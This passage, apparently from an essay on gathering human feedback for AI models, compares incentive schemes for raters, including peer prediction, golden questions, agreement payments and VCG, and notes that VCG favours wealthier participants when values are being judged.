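Raters who do not know how others feel may still be honest, since their own preference is some evidence of what others prefer. A rater who starts out considering every possible division of opinion equally likely should, after taking their own preference into account, expect two-thirds of their peers to share it. Repeated rounds can remove this reason for honesty, because a rater who keeps missing the bonus will learn that they are in the minority. Repetition can also help. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*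 (2022) shows that raters who adapt to their rewards converge on truthful reports under one agreement-based scheme, but the proof covers only two-answer tasks and certain ways of learning.

Hao and Duan avoid the objection in their 2026 paper by limiting the method to questions with a checkable answer. This claim is narrower and more defensible than the one in the 2024 paper, which used customers' preferences as the truth.

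### Matching the method to the question

For factual judgements, weight updating suits a developer who can check the answers later, and golden questions suit one who can check some of them in advance. If nobody can check the answers, agreement payments are an option when raters are judging the same underlying quality, such as which summary is more accurate.

Of these methods, only VCG treats disagreement about values as legitimate. A minority that cares strongly can outweigh a majority that cares little. But VCG measures how much people care by what they would pay, which favours the rich. In the Pell Grant example, the students who most need the information have the least money to bid. VCG is therefore more suitable for companies sharing the cost of a model than for citizens choosing its principles.

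When citizens or paid raters judge values, a developer can pay a flat fee, give everyone a fixed weight, and reward effort only on separate factual questions. People with different values would need to agree on the answers to those questions. Using a golden question about whether a joke is offensive could again penalize minority views.
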